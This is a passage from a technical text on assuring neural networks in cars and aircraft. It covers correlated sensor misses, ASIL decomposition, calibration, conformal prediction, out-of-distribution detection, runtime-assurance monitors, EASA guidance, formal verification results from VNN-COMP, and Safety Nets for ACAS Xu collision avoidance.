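The gain from the second sensor is large. Within 10 metres, lidar alone misses 15.6% of objects, and the two sensors together miss a third as many. The gain would be larger still if the sensors' misses were independent. The shortfall is proportionally worse in the right-hand column, even though the correlation there is lower, because a given correlation matters more when misses are rare.

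The miss rates are high partly because they are measured on single frames, include distant objects and count a badly placed box as a miss. Distance probably explains some of the correlation for pedestrians, since a person 60 metres away is hard for both sensors to detect. Cao and colleagues did not analyse weather or lighting, so the figures cannot show how the overlap changes in fog or at night.

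*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes when it is reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently and when it is not. The assumption is reasonable in the paper's example of low sun blinding a camera while the radar keeps measuring distances. It can be wrong when software freezes or delays the data before fusion, or when bad weather coincides with a worn or misaligned sensor. The symptoms may then look like ordinary clutter, and the fusion software may accept them as real objects.

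### Splitting an integrity requirement

Car makers have an incentive to claim that redundant parts are independent. ISO 26262 gives each safety requirement an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D, which determines how rigorous development and verification must be. A rule called ASIL decomposition lets engineers replace one requirement with two redundant ones at lower levels if each achieves the safety goal by itself and the parts that implement them are sufficiently independent. *ASIL Decomposition*, an anonymous set of engineering notes, gives the example of a steering controller whose level D requirement becomes two at level B.

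*ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that both requirements keep the original level unless the two channels are sufficiently independent. Engineers must therefore carry out a dependent failure analysis. They look for single causes that could defeat both channels, trace how each would spread and show what prevents it. For the brake, these causes would include a shared power supply and a shared windscreen. The analysis should also cover shared training images, labelling instructions and pretrained base networks.

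People who helped draft the standard wrote in *ASIL Decomposition: The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2013) that the rule concerns systematic failures and does not lower the level for random hardware faults. They added that companies had not always applied it as intended. A network's errors are systematic, but ISO (2018) excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems from the part of the standard that contains these rules. Two channels could have separate processors, power supplies and compilers and still both miss a man in a dark coat while every component works as designed. For this reason, the 2019 paper also proposes ways to extend dependent failure analysis to the technological shortcomings of sensors and algorithms.

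### How much credit to give a second channel

Redundancy is worth having even when the channels' failures are partly correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, a second channel cuts the miss rate to about a third, which may be easier than achieving the same reduction by improving one network. Redundancy also protects against faults that training cannot prevent, such as a dead camera. The dispute is over how much credit a manufacturer may take for it in a safety calculation.

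A large correlation is easy to detect. If each channel misses 1% of encounters, a test on 10,000 encounters produces about 31 double misses at r = 0.3 and about one if the channels are independent. Now suppose that each channel misses only 1 in 1,000 and r is 0.01, which looks negligible. Both miss with probability

0.001² + 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.000011,

eleven times the figure for independence. The manufacturer would expect one double miss in about 91,000 encounters. At one encounter per 100,000 km, that is 9.1 billion km of driving.

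Measuring the correlation between failures on more common errors and assuming it holds for rare ones is unsafe, because the overlap among the worst third of medical images may differ from the overlap among the worst thousandth. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates life-critical systems require, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom. A manufacturer who multiplies two small miss rates is therefore assuming, without measurements to support it, that the failures are independent.

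## Estimating uncertainty and handing over control

A second channel does not help when both channels miss the same pedestrian. Engineers can also try to detect the network's failures while the system is running. A monitor checks the network or its inputs and, when it detects a problem, triggers a fallback, which is a simpler controller or action, such as slowing the car down. This prevents a collision only if both the monitor and the fallback work. If the monitor detects 90% of the pedestrians that the network misses, and slowing down prevents 80% of the collisions in those cases, the arrangement prevents 72% of the collisions that the network's misses would have caused.

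### What a confidence figure means

The last layer of a classifier produces one number v for each category. A function called softmax turns these numbers into positive values that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ) ÷ [exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + … + exp(vₙ)].

The network outputs the category with the largest value, and developers call that value its confidence. Cima and colleagues note that it is tempting to read the confidence as the probability of being right. This reading is correct only if the network is calibrated, which means that for every p

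P(output is correct | confidence = p) = p.

If a neural network is well calibrated, about 30% of its outputs with 70% confidence should be wrong, measured over many such outputs. Researchers observed in 2005 that neural networks tended to be well calibrated. According to Cima and colleagues, Guo and colleagues had found by 2017 that this was no longer true of larger networks that used newer methods of training and regularisation.

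Developers can repair calibration after training. Temperature scaling divides each of the network's outputs v by one number T before applying softmax. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on the validation set. If the brake's network produces 4 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "no pedestrian", its confidence is 98.2% at T = 1 and 88.1% at T = 2. Platt scaling, which Cima and colleagues describe as simple and effective, fits a linear model instead of a single number.

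With only two categories, temperature scaling changes the confidence of every image but not how the images rank by confidence. A monitor that flags the 1% of images with the lowest confidence will therefore flag the same images before and after scaling. Scaling makes the confidence figures match the network's actual accuracy more closely, but it doesn't help the monitor find more of the missed pedestrians.

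A calibrated network can also be useless. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) describes a forecast that never changes but passes the usual calibration tests because it matches the long-run distribution of outcomes. The equivalent for the brake is a network that outputs a 5% probability of a pedestrian for every image in a collection where 5% of images contain one.

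Calibration is hard to check at the confidence levels that matter for safety. If a well-calibrated network outputs "no pedestrian" with 99.9% confidence on 10,000 images, about 10 of them should contain a pedestrian. If 20 do, the true figure is nearer 99.8%, and the risk is twice as high as stated. With only 1,000 images, the difference would be between 1 pedestrian and 2, which could easily be chance.

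### Two kinds of doubt

Aleatory uncertainty comes from the input itself. Cima and colleagues show a 12-megapixel photograph in which a helicopter occupies a single pixel, too little for any network to identify it reliably. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned, and more training data can reduce it.

The disagreement within an ensemble helps to separate them. Suppose three networks each output a 50% probability of a pedestrian, and on another image they output 98%, 50% and 2%. The average is 50% both times. If p̄ is the average, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

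p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

For the first image this is 0.25 = 0.25 + 0, so all the uncertainty is within the individual networks' outputs. For the second it is about 0.25 = 0.10 + 0.15, and the larger part is disagreement between the networks, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

Agreement among networks is much weaker evidence, because networks that share a pretrained base may all output "no pedestrian" for a person lying in the road. Cima and colleagues also suggest treating successive frames as repeated measurements, or adding noise to one image and watching how the output varies. Both methods can expose an isolated error, but probably not one that persists from frame to frame.

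When a network outputs a position or a distance, developers can train it to output its own error estimate as well. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) does this for each feature that a network detects in a camera image during landing. Assuming errors follow a bell curve, the loss for one coordinate is, apart from a constant,

log σ + (y − μ)² ÷ (2σ²),

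where y is the true position, μ the predicted one and σ the predicted size of the error. If the typical error is 2 pixels, the loss is 2.0 for σ = 1, about 1.2 for σ = 2 and 1.5 for σ = 4. The network therefore does best by predicting the error it actually makes, and both boasting and excessive caution cost it something.

The landing system then uses a check from satellite navigation. A GPS receiver usually gets more satellite signals than it needs to calculate its position, so it can test whether one of them is inconsistent with the rest. For the camera, the known shape of the runway provides the extra information. Software calculates the aircraft's position, compares the detected points with where they should appear from that position, and divides each discrepancy by σ, the error the network predicted. A discrepancy of 8 pixels where the network predicted an error of 2 is four times the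 predicted error and suggests a fault. But if the network marks the corners of a neighbouring runway with the same dimensions, the points are consistent with one another and the check passes.

### Sets that contain the truth at a chosen rate

Conformal prediction replaces the single output with a set of possible answers, and it guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The guarantee requires no assumption about the quality of the network. The manufacturer of the brake would hold back n labelled images from training and proceed as follows:

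1. For each image, calculate the score s = 1 − the probability that the network gave to the correct label.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate α, and let q be the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
3. For a new image, output every label whose score is at most q.

If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 scores. The score therefore has at least a 1 − α chance of being among the k smallest, in which case the set contains the correct label.

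With 9,999 images and an error rate of 0.1%, k is 9,990. If the 9,990th smallest score is 0.97, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 3%. When the network assigns 98% to "no pedestrian" and 2% to "pedestrian", the set contains only "no pedestrian". When it assigns 90% and 10%, the set contains both labels, and the car can slow down in response. A poor network still satisfies the guarantee, but it produces many two-label sets, so the car often slows down.

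The guarantee is an average over all images, which limits its usefulness for safety. If 5% of the images contain a pedestrian, the sets could be right for every other image and still leave out "pedestrian" for 2% of the pedestrian images, because these errors would affect only 0.1% of all images (5% × 2%). The manufacturer can avoid this by calibrating on pedestrian images alone.

The same thing happens with conditions nobody has separated. Suppose the sets contain the truth 95% of the time overall, and 5% of cases occur at night. Coverage could then be 97% by day and only 57% at night, since

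0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 57% = 95%.

Calibrating separately for night restores the guarantee there, but the manufacturer must know to separate night images and must have enough of them. For an error rate of 0.1%, the method needs at least 999 images per group, and with fewer it has to include every label. Each narrower group, such as wet nights or wet nights with a child in dark clothing, would need at least 999 images of its own.

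Ordinary confidence figures have the same weakness. Valentin shows that predictions can be perfectly calibrated over all inputs but miscalibrated for particular input values, and proposes that certification should test calibration within subgroups as well as overall.

### When conditions change

Conformal prediction and temperature scaling both use past data to interpret new outputs. If the car in the last example is driven in a northern winter, when 40% of cases occur at night, overall coverage falls from 95% to 81% even though coverage by day and by night is unchanged. Coverage at night can also fall, for instance if the new streets have no lamps, and neither change would show up in the calculation.

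Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues' classic study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), compared several methods of estimating uncertainty on increasingly distorted test images. Every method's estimates got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images but did worse than other methods on distorted ones, because the best temperature for familiar images is not the best for unfamiliar ones. Ensembles deteriorated least, even with only about five members.

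In that study, good calibration on familiar data did not reliably predict good calibration on distorted data. D'Amour and colleagues' networks for diabetic eye disease later showed the same problem with a new camera. Cima and colleagues therefore hold that training a network to output its own uncertainty makes sense only for inputs like those it was trained on. A separate check has to establish whether an input resembles the training data.

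### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input could have come from the conditions developers built the network for. The simplest version compares operating parameters with fixed limits. For the aircraft detector, Cima and colleagues list altitude, speed, time of day and location. These limits are easy to explain and check, but the people who choose the parameters can leave out one that matters.

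Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, apply the idea to a self-parking car. They start from the hazard of hitting a pedestrian, trace the conditions that could contribute to it, and define grades for each. Fog, for instance, has five grades, and in the thickest, visibility is below 60 metres. A Bayesian network, which links causes and effects by probabilities, combines these conditions with the uncertainty from the model and its data. While the car is moving, the network calculates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

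They also let an algorithm refine the limits from simulated drives, and some of the resulting rules look wrong. One rule refuses operation at speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another accepts speeds above 56.64 km/h if no more than 1.84 cm of rain falls per hour. In heavier rain at those speeds, the rules accept fog values up to 2,615 and refuse higher ones. If fog means visibility in metres, as in their table of grades, the rules let the car drive in thicker fog but not in thinner fog. Perhaps the simulator measures fog differently, or the algorithm fitted chance patterns in these particular runs. An engineer can spot the oddity by reading the rules, which nobody can do with a network's weights.

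Image-quality measures describe the images a camera delivers. Brightness is the average intensity of an image, contrast is the standard deviation of its grey values, and entropy indicates how much texture it contains. Developers set a permitted range for each. Cima and colleagues recommend calculating them for parts of the image too, since a bright street scene can have a pedestrian in one dark corner. They warn against relying on automatic correction, because brightening a dark image brings its average intensity into the permitted range but does not restore detail the camera failed to record.

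Neither kind of measure would detect a camel on the road in good light, so developers train a second network to recognise such unfamiliar inputs. This is difficult because images have so many dimensions. Even a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. An autoencoder compresses each image to a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. After training on familiar images, it usually rebuilds them well, so a large error suggests that an image is unfamiliar.

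If a set of compressed images has the wrong distribution, the originals do too. But the compression discards information, so the originals may be abnormal in some way that the compressed images don't show.

Valentin points out that under simple methods, the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs often overlap considerably. Suppose the scores follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are two standard deviations apart. The detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one, is then 0.92. Despite this high AUC, the detector catches only 37% of unfamiliar images if the manufacturer allows alarms on just 1% of familiar ones. A safety argument therefore needs the detection rate at the false-alarm rate the system can tolerate, which a benchmark that reports only the AUC leaves out.

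It is also unclear what should count as unfamiliar. Valentin describes two features, each with values A and B, where the training data contain every combination except B with B. A network might handle that combination well, which would make an alarm needless. The opposite case is worse for the brake, whose network misses some pedestrians in dark coats on unlit roads even though its training data include them. An ideal detector of unfamiliar inputs would raise no alarm, because such scenes are familiar.

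### Deciding when to intervene

Suppose a monitor for the brake combines all these signals. The network misses 1 encounter in 1,000, and the monitor catches 90% of the misses. It also raises an alarm in 1% of the encounters that the network handles correctly. Over a million encounters:

| | Network misses the pedestrian | Network detects the pedestrian | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
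| No alarm | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| All | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms are real, or about 8%. The monitor is still valuable because it reduces unnoticed misses from 1,000 to 100. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile if a missed pedestrian does more than about 11 times as much harm as a needless intervention. Improving the network makes each alarm less likely to be real. If the network missed the pedestrian in only 1 of 10,000 encounters and the monitor stayed the same, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real.

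In this table the false alarms are almost harmless, because every encounter is by definition a situation in which the car must brake. False alarms do more harm during the rest of the driving. At the target rate, there is one missed encounter per 100 million km. A monitor that intervened needlessly once every 10,000 km would do so 10,000 times over that distance and catch 0.9 misses on average. If each needless intervention did even 1/11,000 as much harm as a missed encounter, the monitor would do more harm than good. Slowing gently might do less harm than that, but hard braking on a motorway probably would not.

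Developers can also let the network abstain, so that it gives no answer when its confidence is low. This raises its score on the images it does answer, sometimes impressively. Suppose the brake's network abstains in 5% of encounters and misses only 0.03% of the others. To keep the total within the target of 0.1%, the fallback may fail in a fraction f of the abstentions, where

0.95 × 0.0003 + 0.05 × f ≤ 0.001,

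which gives f of about 1.4%. The abstentions are mostly the difficult encounters, and a simple fallback must now handle almost 99 in 100 of them. When Kläs and colleagues counted only unflagged misses of stop signs as failures, they relied in the same way on the vehicle doing something safe with each flag.

The 90% figure may also be too high, because a developer estimates it only from misses that somebody has found. The undiscovered misses may be those in which the network was confident and the scene looked ordinary. If these made up a third of all misses, and the monitor caught none of them but 95% of the rest, it would catch about 63% overall.

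### Resting trust on simple parts

Aviation software must do what its requirements state and nothing else. Engineers normally show this by tracing each piece of code to a requirement, which is impossible for a network's weights. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) proposes leaving the network unverified and surrounding it with parts that engineers can verify. The network may still behave unexpectedly, but these parts should prevent that behavior from affecting safety.

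His design follows ASTM F3269-17, a standard practice for unmanned aircraft that contain software too complex to certify in the usual way. The standard divides the system into four parts:

| Part | Task | In Cofer's taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Controls the vehicle in normal operation | A network that estimates the position of the runway's centre line from camera images, to guide steering |
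| Safety monitor | Detects unsafe behaviour | Separate estimates from GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors |
| Switch | Transfers control | Selection and contingency software, generated from formal specifications with a proof of correctness |
| Recovery function | Restores an acceptable level of safety | Slowing down or stopping |

Only the last three parts need to be fully verified. Cima and colleagues report that an appendix to the standard applies the scheme to a human pilot as the complex function, with a monitor and recovery system that prevent flight into terrain.

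The taxiing aircraft has to stay on the runway without stopping unnecessarily. The monitors estimate how far it is from the centre line. The preferred one adds up GPS velocity measurements over time. Conventional image processing looks for the line itself; it can correct the GPS estimate, and it takes over if GPS fails or becomes less accurate. If neither is available, the software uses measured acceleration. This estimate drifts quickly (a constant error of 0.01 m/s² causes a position error of 18 metres after a minute), so it is useful only for a short time.

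The software also predicts where the aircraft would come to rest if it braked now, and it chooses whether to continue at normal speed, slow down or stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some needless stops. Another monitor tests whether the network's input resembles its training data, but Cofer uses it only to let the aircraft recover after a temporary intervention. Cima and colleagues quote a related account of the system, which describes this monitor as "not a trusted component" and states that it does not enforce safety.

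To test the design, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened and, according to Cofer, kept the aircraft safe. This is good evidence that the architecture can contain a badly trained network, but it doesn't show how often the monitors themselves fail. The vision monitor, like the network, depends on camera images, so low sun could mislead both at once.

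The example suits the architecture unusually well because the safety requirement concerns the aircraft's position, which GPS can measure without recognising anything in an image. For the emergency brake, the monitor would need to detect whether a pedestrian is in front of the car, which is the same task the network was meant to perform.

### Objections to relying on monitors

Cima and colleagues' main objection to the monitor is that recognising danger can be as hard as the original task, and proving that the monitor works is then at least as hard as proving that the network does. In traffic detection, for example, the danger is an aircraft that the system has not seen. If developers can build a complex monitor good enough to find such aircraft, they would probably get a more reliable system by putting the same capability into the detector. Cofer himself asks whether engineers can define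 monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network.

They object to the recovery function because a safe state may not exist or may be hard to reach. Braking to a standstill is easy to implement for a car or a taxiing aircraft, but stopping can be dangerous on a motorway or an active runway, and it disrupts everyone else. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its recovery function has to fly, avoid other traffic and land, which is most of what the complex function did.

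Even a perfect monitor only detects the network's failures; it does not prevent them. If a braking network fails in half of all encounters, but a monitor detects every failure and a fallback always stops the car in time, nobody is hit. The fallback must then handle half the encounters, and someone has to show that it can. For a function such as landing guidance, detecting missing or wrong output is not enough, because the aircraft still needs correct output to land.

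Cima and colleagues add that switching between controllers can cause failures, because a system with two controllers behaves in more complicated ways than one with a single controller. They draw a comparison with the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, where in their view a safety architecture of this kind failed after maintenance or testing. The comparison needs more support than the one footnote they give it, but the general point is sound. If the brake's monitor switches between alarm and no alarm in successive frames, the car could alternate between braking and accelerating, which neither controller would do alone.

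A defender of monitors can answer that these objections concern hard cases. If a simple, independent measurement settles whether the system is safe, as on the runway, and stopping is acceptable, the argument for the architecture is strong. Cima and colleagues accept that it can be a valid solution in such cases, but they reject it as a general substitute for evidence about the network. They prefer to give the network the smallest possible task, such as finding aircraft in single images, and leave tracking and control to conventional software. They want the network, the tracking software and the detector of unfamiliar inputs to meet a high assurance level together, and they would not lower that level because a monitor had been added. They also want an estimate of how often the detector will miss unfamiliar inputs.

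At the time of that work, EASA did not recognise the ASTM standard as an acceptable means of compliance. Its latest guidance gives monitoring a larger role without clearly changing that position. In June 2026 EASA (2026) opened a new issue of its concept paper on AI for comment, which for the first time covers operations where the human user is remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters, reports a proposal for "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring in place of a human. According to the same essay, a system's required assurance level can be lowered by one step if the system has a demonstrated net safety benefit, but never where its failure would be catastrophic.

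EASA (2026), in a summary for a conference of aviation authorities that September, still asks for evidence, including performance monitoring, that an AI system performs its intended function safely within its declared operating conditions. The independent overseer therefore looks like an addition to assurance of the network, although the concept paper is a draft and may change. According to the summary, an AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. An engineer can check a maintenance report that way before anyone acts on it, but a car approaching a pedestrian has only about a second, which is too short for such a check.

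## Proving properties of the network

Formal verification tries to prove before deployment that a network cannot produce certain outputs, whereas a monitor checks the network while it runs. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) describe the property to be proved as a precondition, which defines a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy for every input in that set. A verification tool proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input that breaks it) or stops without an answer.

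Testing cannot replace such a proof, because the input sets are too large. A common property, local robustness, requires the network to give the correct label for every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount. Each of the small images in the CIFAR-10 dataset has 3,072 colour values. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, a single image has 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, possible versions.

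A tool is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. A complete tool also always reaches an answer eventually, although it may take impractically long.

### Bounding an output by hand

Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and a single ReLU unit:

h = x₁ + x₂,  a = ReLU(h),  y = a − x₁.

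Suppose the output y must never exceed 1.5. The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity. Since h lies between −2 and 2, a lies between 0 and 2. The term −x₁ is at most 1, so y is at most 3. This bound is valid but too loose to prove the property, because it combines a = 2, which requires x₁ = 1, with −x₁ = 1, which requires x₁ = −1.

Linear bound propagation also tracks how a depends on the inputs. If h can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, a straight line bounds the ReLU function from above:

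a ≤ u(h − l) ÷ (u − l).

Here l = −2 and u = 2, so a ≤ 1 + h/2. Substituting this into the output gives

y ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 − x₁ = 1 − x₁/2 + x₂/2 ≤ 2.

The bound is tighter but still above 1.5. Branch and bound proves the property by splitting the problem into two cases. If h is at least 0, then a = h and y = x₂, which is at most 1. If h is negative, then a = 0 and y = −x₁, which is also at most 1. So y never exceeds 1 for any input, and the property holds.

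In a larger network, the tool computes such bounds layer by layer, and they usually become looser in later layers. It splits only units whose input could have either sign, and it stops splitting a case once the bounds are tight enough to decide it. But in the worst case, each additional unit doubles the number of cases, so 300 units could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Exact solvers treat the same problem as a search for a counterexample. They write the network as linear equations with an either-or choice for each ReLU unit, add the condition that the property fails (here, y > 1.5), and look for a solution. If none exists, the property holds. Some exact solvers use mixed-integer programming, which represents each choice by a variable that is 0 or 1. Others use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical search with arithmetic.

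### Verifying collision avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Early prototypes used 45 small networks, each of which takes five numbers describing an encounter with another aircraft (the intruder) and chooses one of five turn advisories. One property to prove might be that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, directly ahead and approaching.

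*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes Reluplex (2017) as the first SMT solver designed for deep neural networks. Reluplex's developers used it to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

Those checks are now a routine exercise in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The property held in 139 cases, and the tools found counterexamples in the other 47. The winner of the competition, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main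 track, including these:

| Task | Parameters in the network | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advisories | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small images, vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small images in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
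| Photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The tool proved all 18 properties of the largest network, but some of these allowed only one pixel to change. It failed to settle more than a third of the tasks for the vision transformers, although these networks are about two thousand times smaller.

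Verification tools are software and have bugs. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. This may be a real advance, but nobody knows the correct answers for these tasks, and on other tasks ACT gave ten results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second and had none. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that other software can check.

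### Certified accuracy and randomised smoothing

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a network gives the correct label and a tool proves that no permitted change alters it. Developers can train networks to make such proofs easier. Ladner and colleagues give figures for two CIFAR-10 networks trained in this way, where each colour value may change by 2 steps out of 255:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Not settled in 1,000 seconds |
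|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network is more accurate, but its certified accuracy is lower. It may still be more robust, because if every unsettled image turned out to be robust, it would lead by 74.6% to 72.6%.

Accuracy falls further when the guarantee covers larger changes. With a limit of 8 steps, the standard-width network has an ordinary accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%. The adversarially trained networks in Bunzel's comparison averaged 87.5% ordinary accuracy at the same limit, but his figures for their resistance come from attacks, and a stronger attack could lower those figures.

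Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's units. Software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise on each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The network gives the most common answer with probability at least p_A and any other answer with probability at most p_B. The combined answer then stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

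R = (σ ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its colour values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve below which a share p of the area lies. With colour values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25, p_A = 99% and p_B = 1%, the certified radius R is 0.58. In an image of 512 by 512 pixels, one colour value can then change by up to 58% of its range if no other value changes. If all 786,432 values change equally, each can change by only about a sixth of a step, where a step is 1/255 of the range.

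The method works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. The probabilities are estimated by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence rather than certainty. If the network gives the same answer for all 1,000 noisy copies, p_A is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.62. Using 100,000 copies increases the radius only to 0.95. The guarantee applies to the combined answer rather than to any single run of the network, so a braking system that receives a frame every tenth of a second would need to run its network a thousand times or more on each frame.

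### Safety Nets

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a planned family of collision avoidance systems that choose advisories using a table of scores. The designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. Solving this model gives every advisory a score in each state, and the system issues the advisory with the highest score. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even the horizontal table, reduced by a factor of about 180, needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB. Researchers therefore trained networks to reproduce the table in less space.

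A network makes some mistakes in reproducing the table, and a wrong advisory could turn an aircraft towards the intruder. Proving ten properties does not exclude this, because the network can satisfy all ten and still differ from the table elsewhere. A Safety Net removes every difference at the points the table contains. Christensen and colleagues built two, for simplified open-source systems called HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. The method has four steps:

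1. Train the networks on every grid point, meaning every combination of input values in the table. There is no separate test set, because the aim is to memorise the table.
2. Run the trained networks on every grid point and compare their advisories with the table's.
3. Store each point where they differ, with the correct advisory, in a lookup table.
4. In flight, round the current state to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the lookup table, issue the stored advisory, and otherwise run the network.

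| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average agreement between networks and table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Agreement of 97.77% would be far too low for a collision avoidance system that relied on the networks alone, since it leaves about 800,000 grid points with a wrong advisory. The lookup table corrects all of them. A network that was right at only half the grid points would work too, as long as the lookup table stored the correct advisories for the other half. The network's accuracy determines how much memory the system needs, while the guarantee comes from the exhaustive check and the lookup table.

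The regulator, EASA, asks developers for a quantified bound on how much worse a network may perform on inputs outside its training data. For large networks, the statistical bounds are usually too loose to be useful. The developers of a Safety Net don't need such a bound, because they have checked every input on which the network can run.

The memory savings are less certain than the guarantee. Christensen and colleagues compare the total size of each Safety Net with the 4 GiB that ACAS X needs. By that comparison, the HCAS Safety Net is about 860 times smaller and the VCAS one about 18 times smaller. But the 4 GiB table is larger than the ones they compressed. HCAS and VCAS choose among at most nine advisories, so a plain table could store each advisory in one byte. It would need about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, in each case less than the corresponding Safety Net.

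The lookup tables are large mainly because each entry takes more than 200 bytes. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a format with 17 bytes per entry would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain table. Even in that format, if the network is wrong at more than one in 17 grid points, the lookup table alone will be larger than the plain table. A network with that many errors would still be safe, but engineers would have no reason to use it instead of the plain table.

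### Limits of the guarantee

A Safety Net is correct only relative to the table. If the table's designers misjudged how intruders manoeuvre, the Safety Net will reproduce the resulting bad advisories exactly. It will also give the wrong advisory if the aircraft's sensors misreport the intruder's position.

The guarantee holds at grid points, but aircraft also fly between them. HCAS stores bearings 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 10,000 feet away, a shift that large moves its assumed position almost 800 feet to the side. The original table-based systems interpolate between neighbouring points instead of rounding.

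Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net, from 2021, that divided the space between grid points into 304,000 boxes. The developers then used verification tools, including Reluplex, to try to prove that the network's advisories were consistent with the lookup table throughout each box. The system used the table instead of the network in every box without a proof. The guarantee covers states between grid points, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

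HCAS and VCAS are also proof-of-concept systems. In HCAS, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion grid points, compared with 53,792 in HCAS, and warn that a production system would need considerably more memory. Whether a network would save memory at that scale remains to be shown.

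### Why cameras are different

Unlike the HCAS networks, the network in the hypothetical emergency brake has no table to compress. Each HCAS network takes three numbers as input, but a camera image consists of hundreds of thousands. Even if a computer could list every possible image, nobody could supply the correct answer for each, because there is no complete definition of a pedestrian.

Researchers therefore usually prove properties of camera networks around individual labelled images. Such a proof shows that small changes to the image do not alter the output, but not that the output is correct. If both the annotators and the network miss a pedestrian, a tool can prove that the network robustly outputs "no pedestrian". The proof also covers only images close to the chosen ones, which excludes images of the same street an hour later.

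The permitted changes are usually very small. Ladner and colleagues include a task in which a network must keep recognising an indoor object while the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second. Four tools proved 93 of the 100 properties. Another task uses a simplified version of the YOLO object detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels. At least one of its boxes must still identify the object after any permitted change, and the winning tool proved this in 66 of 72 cases.

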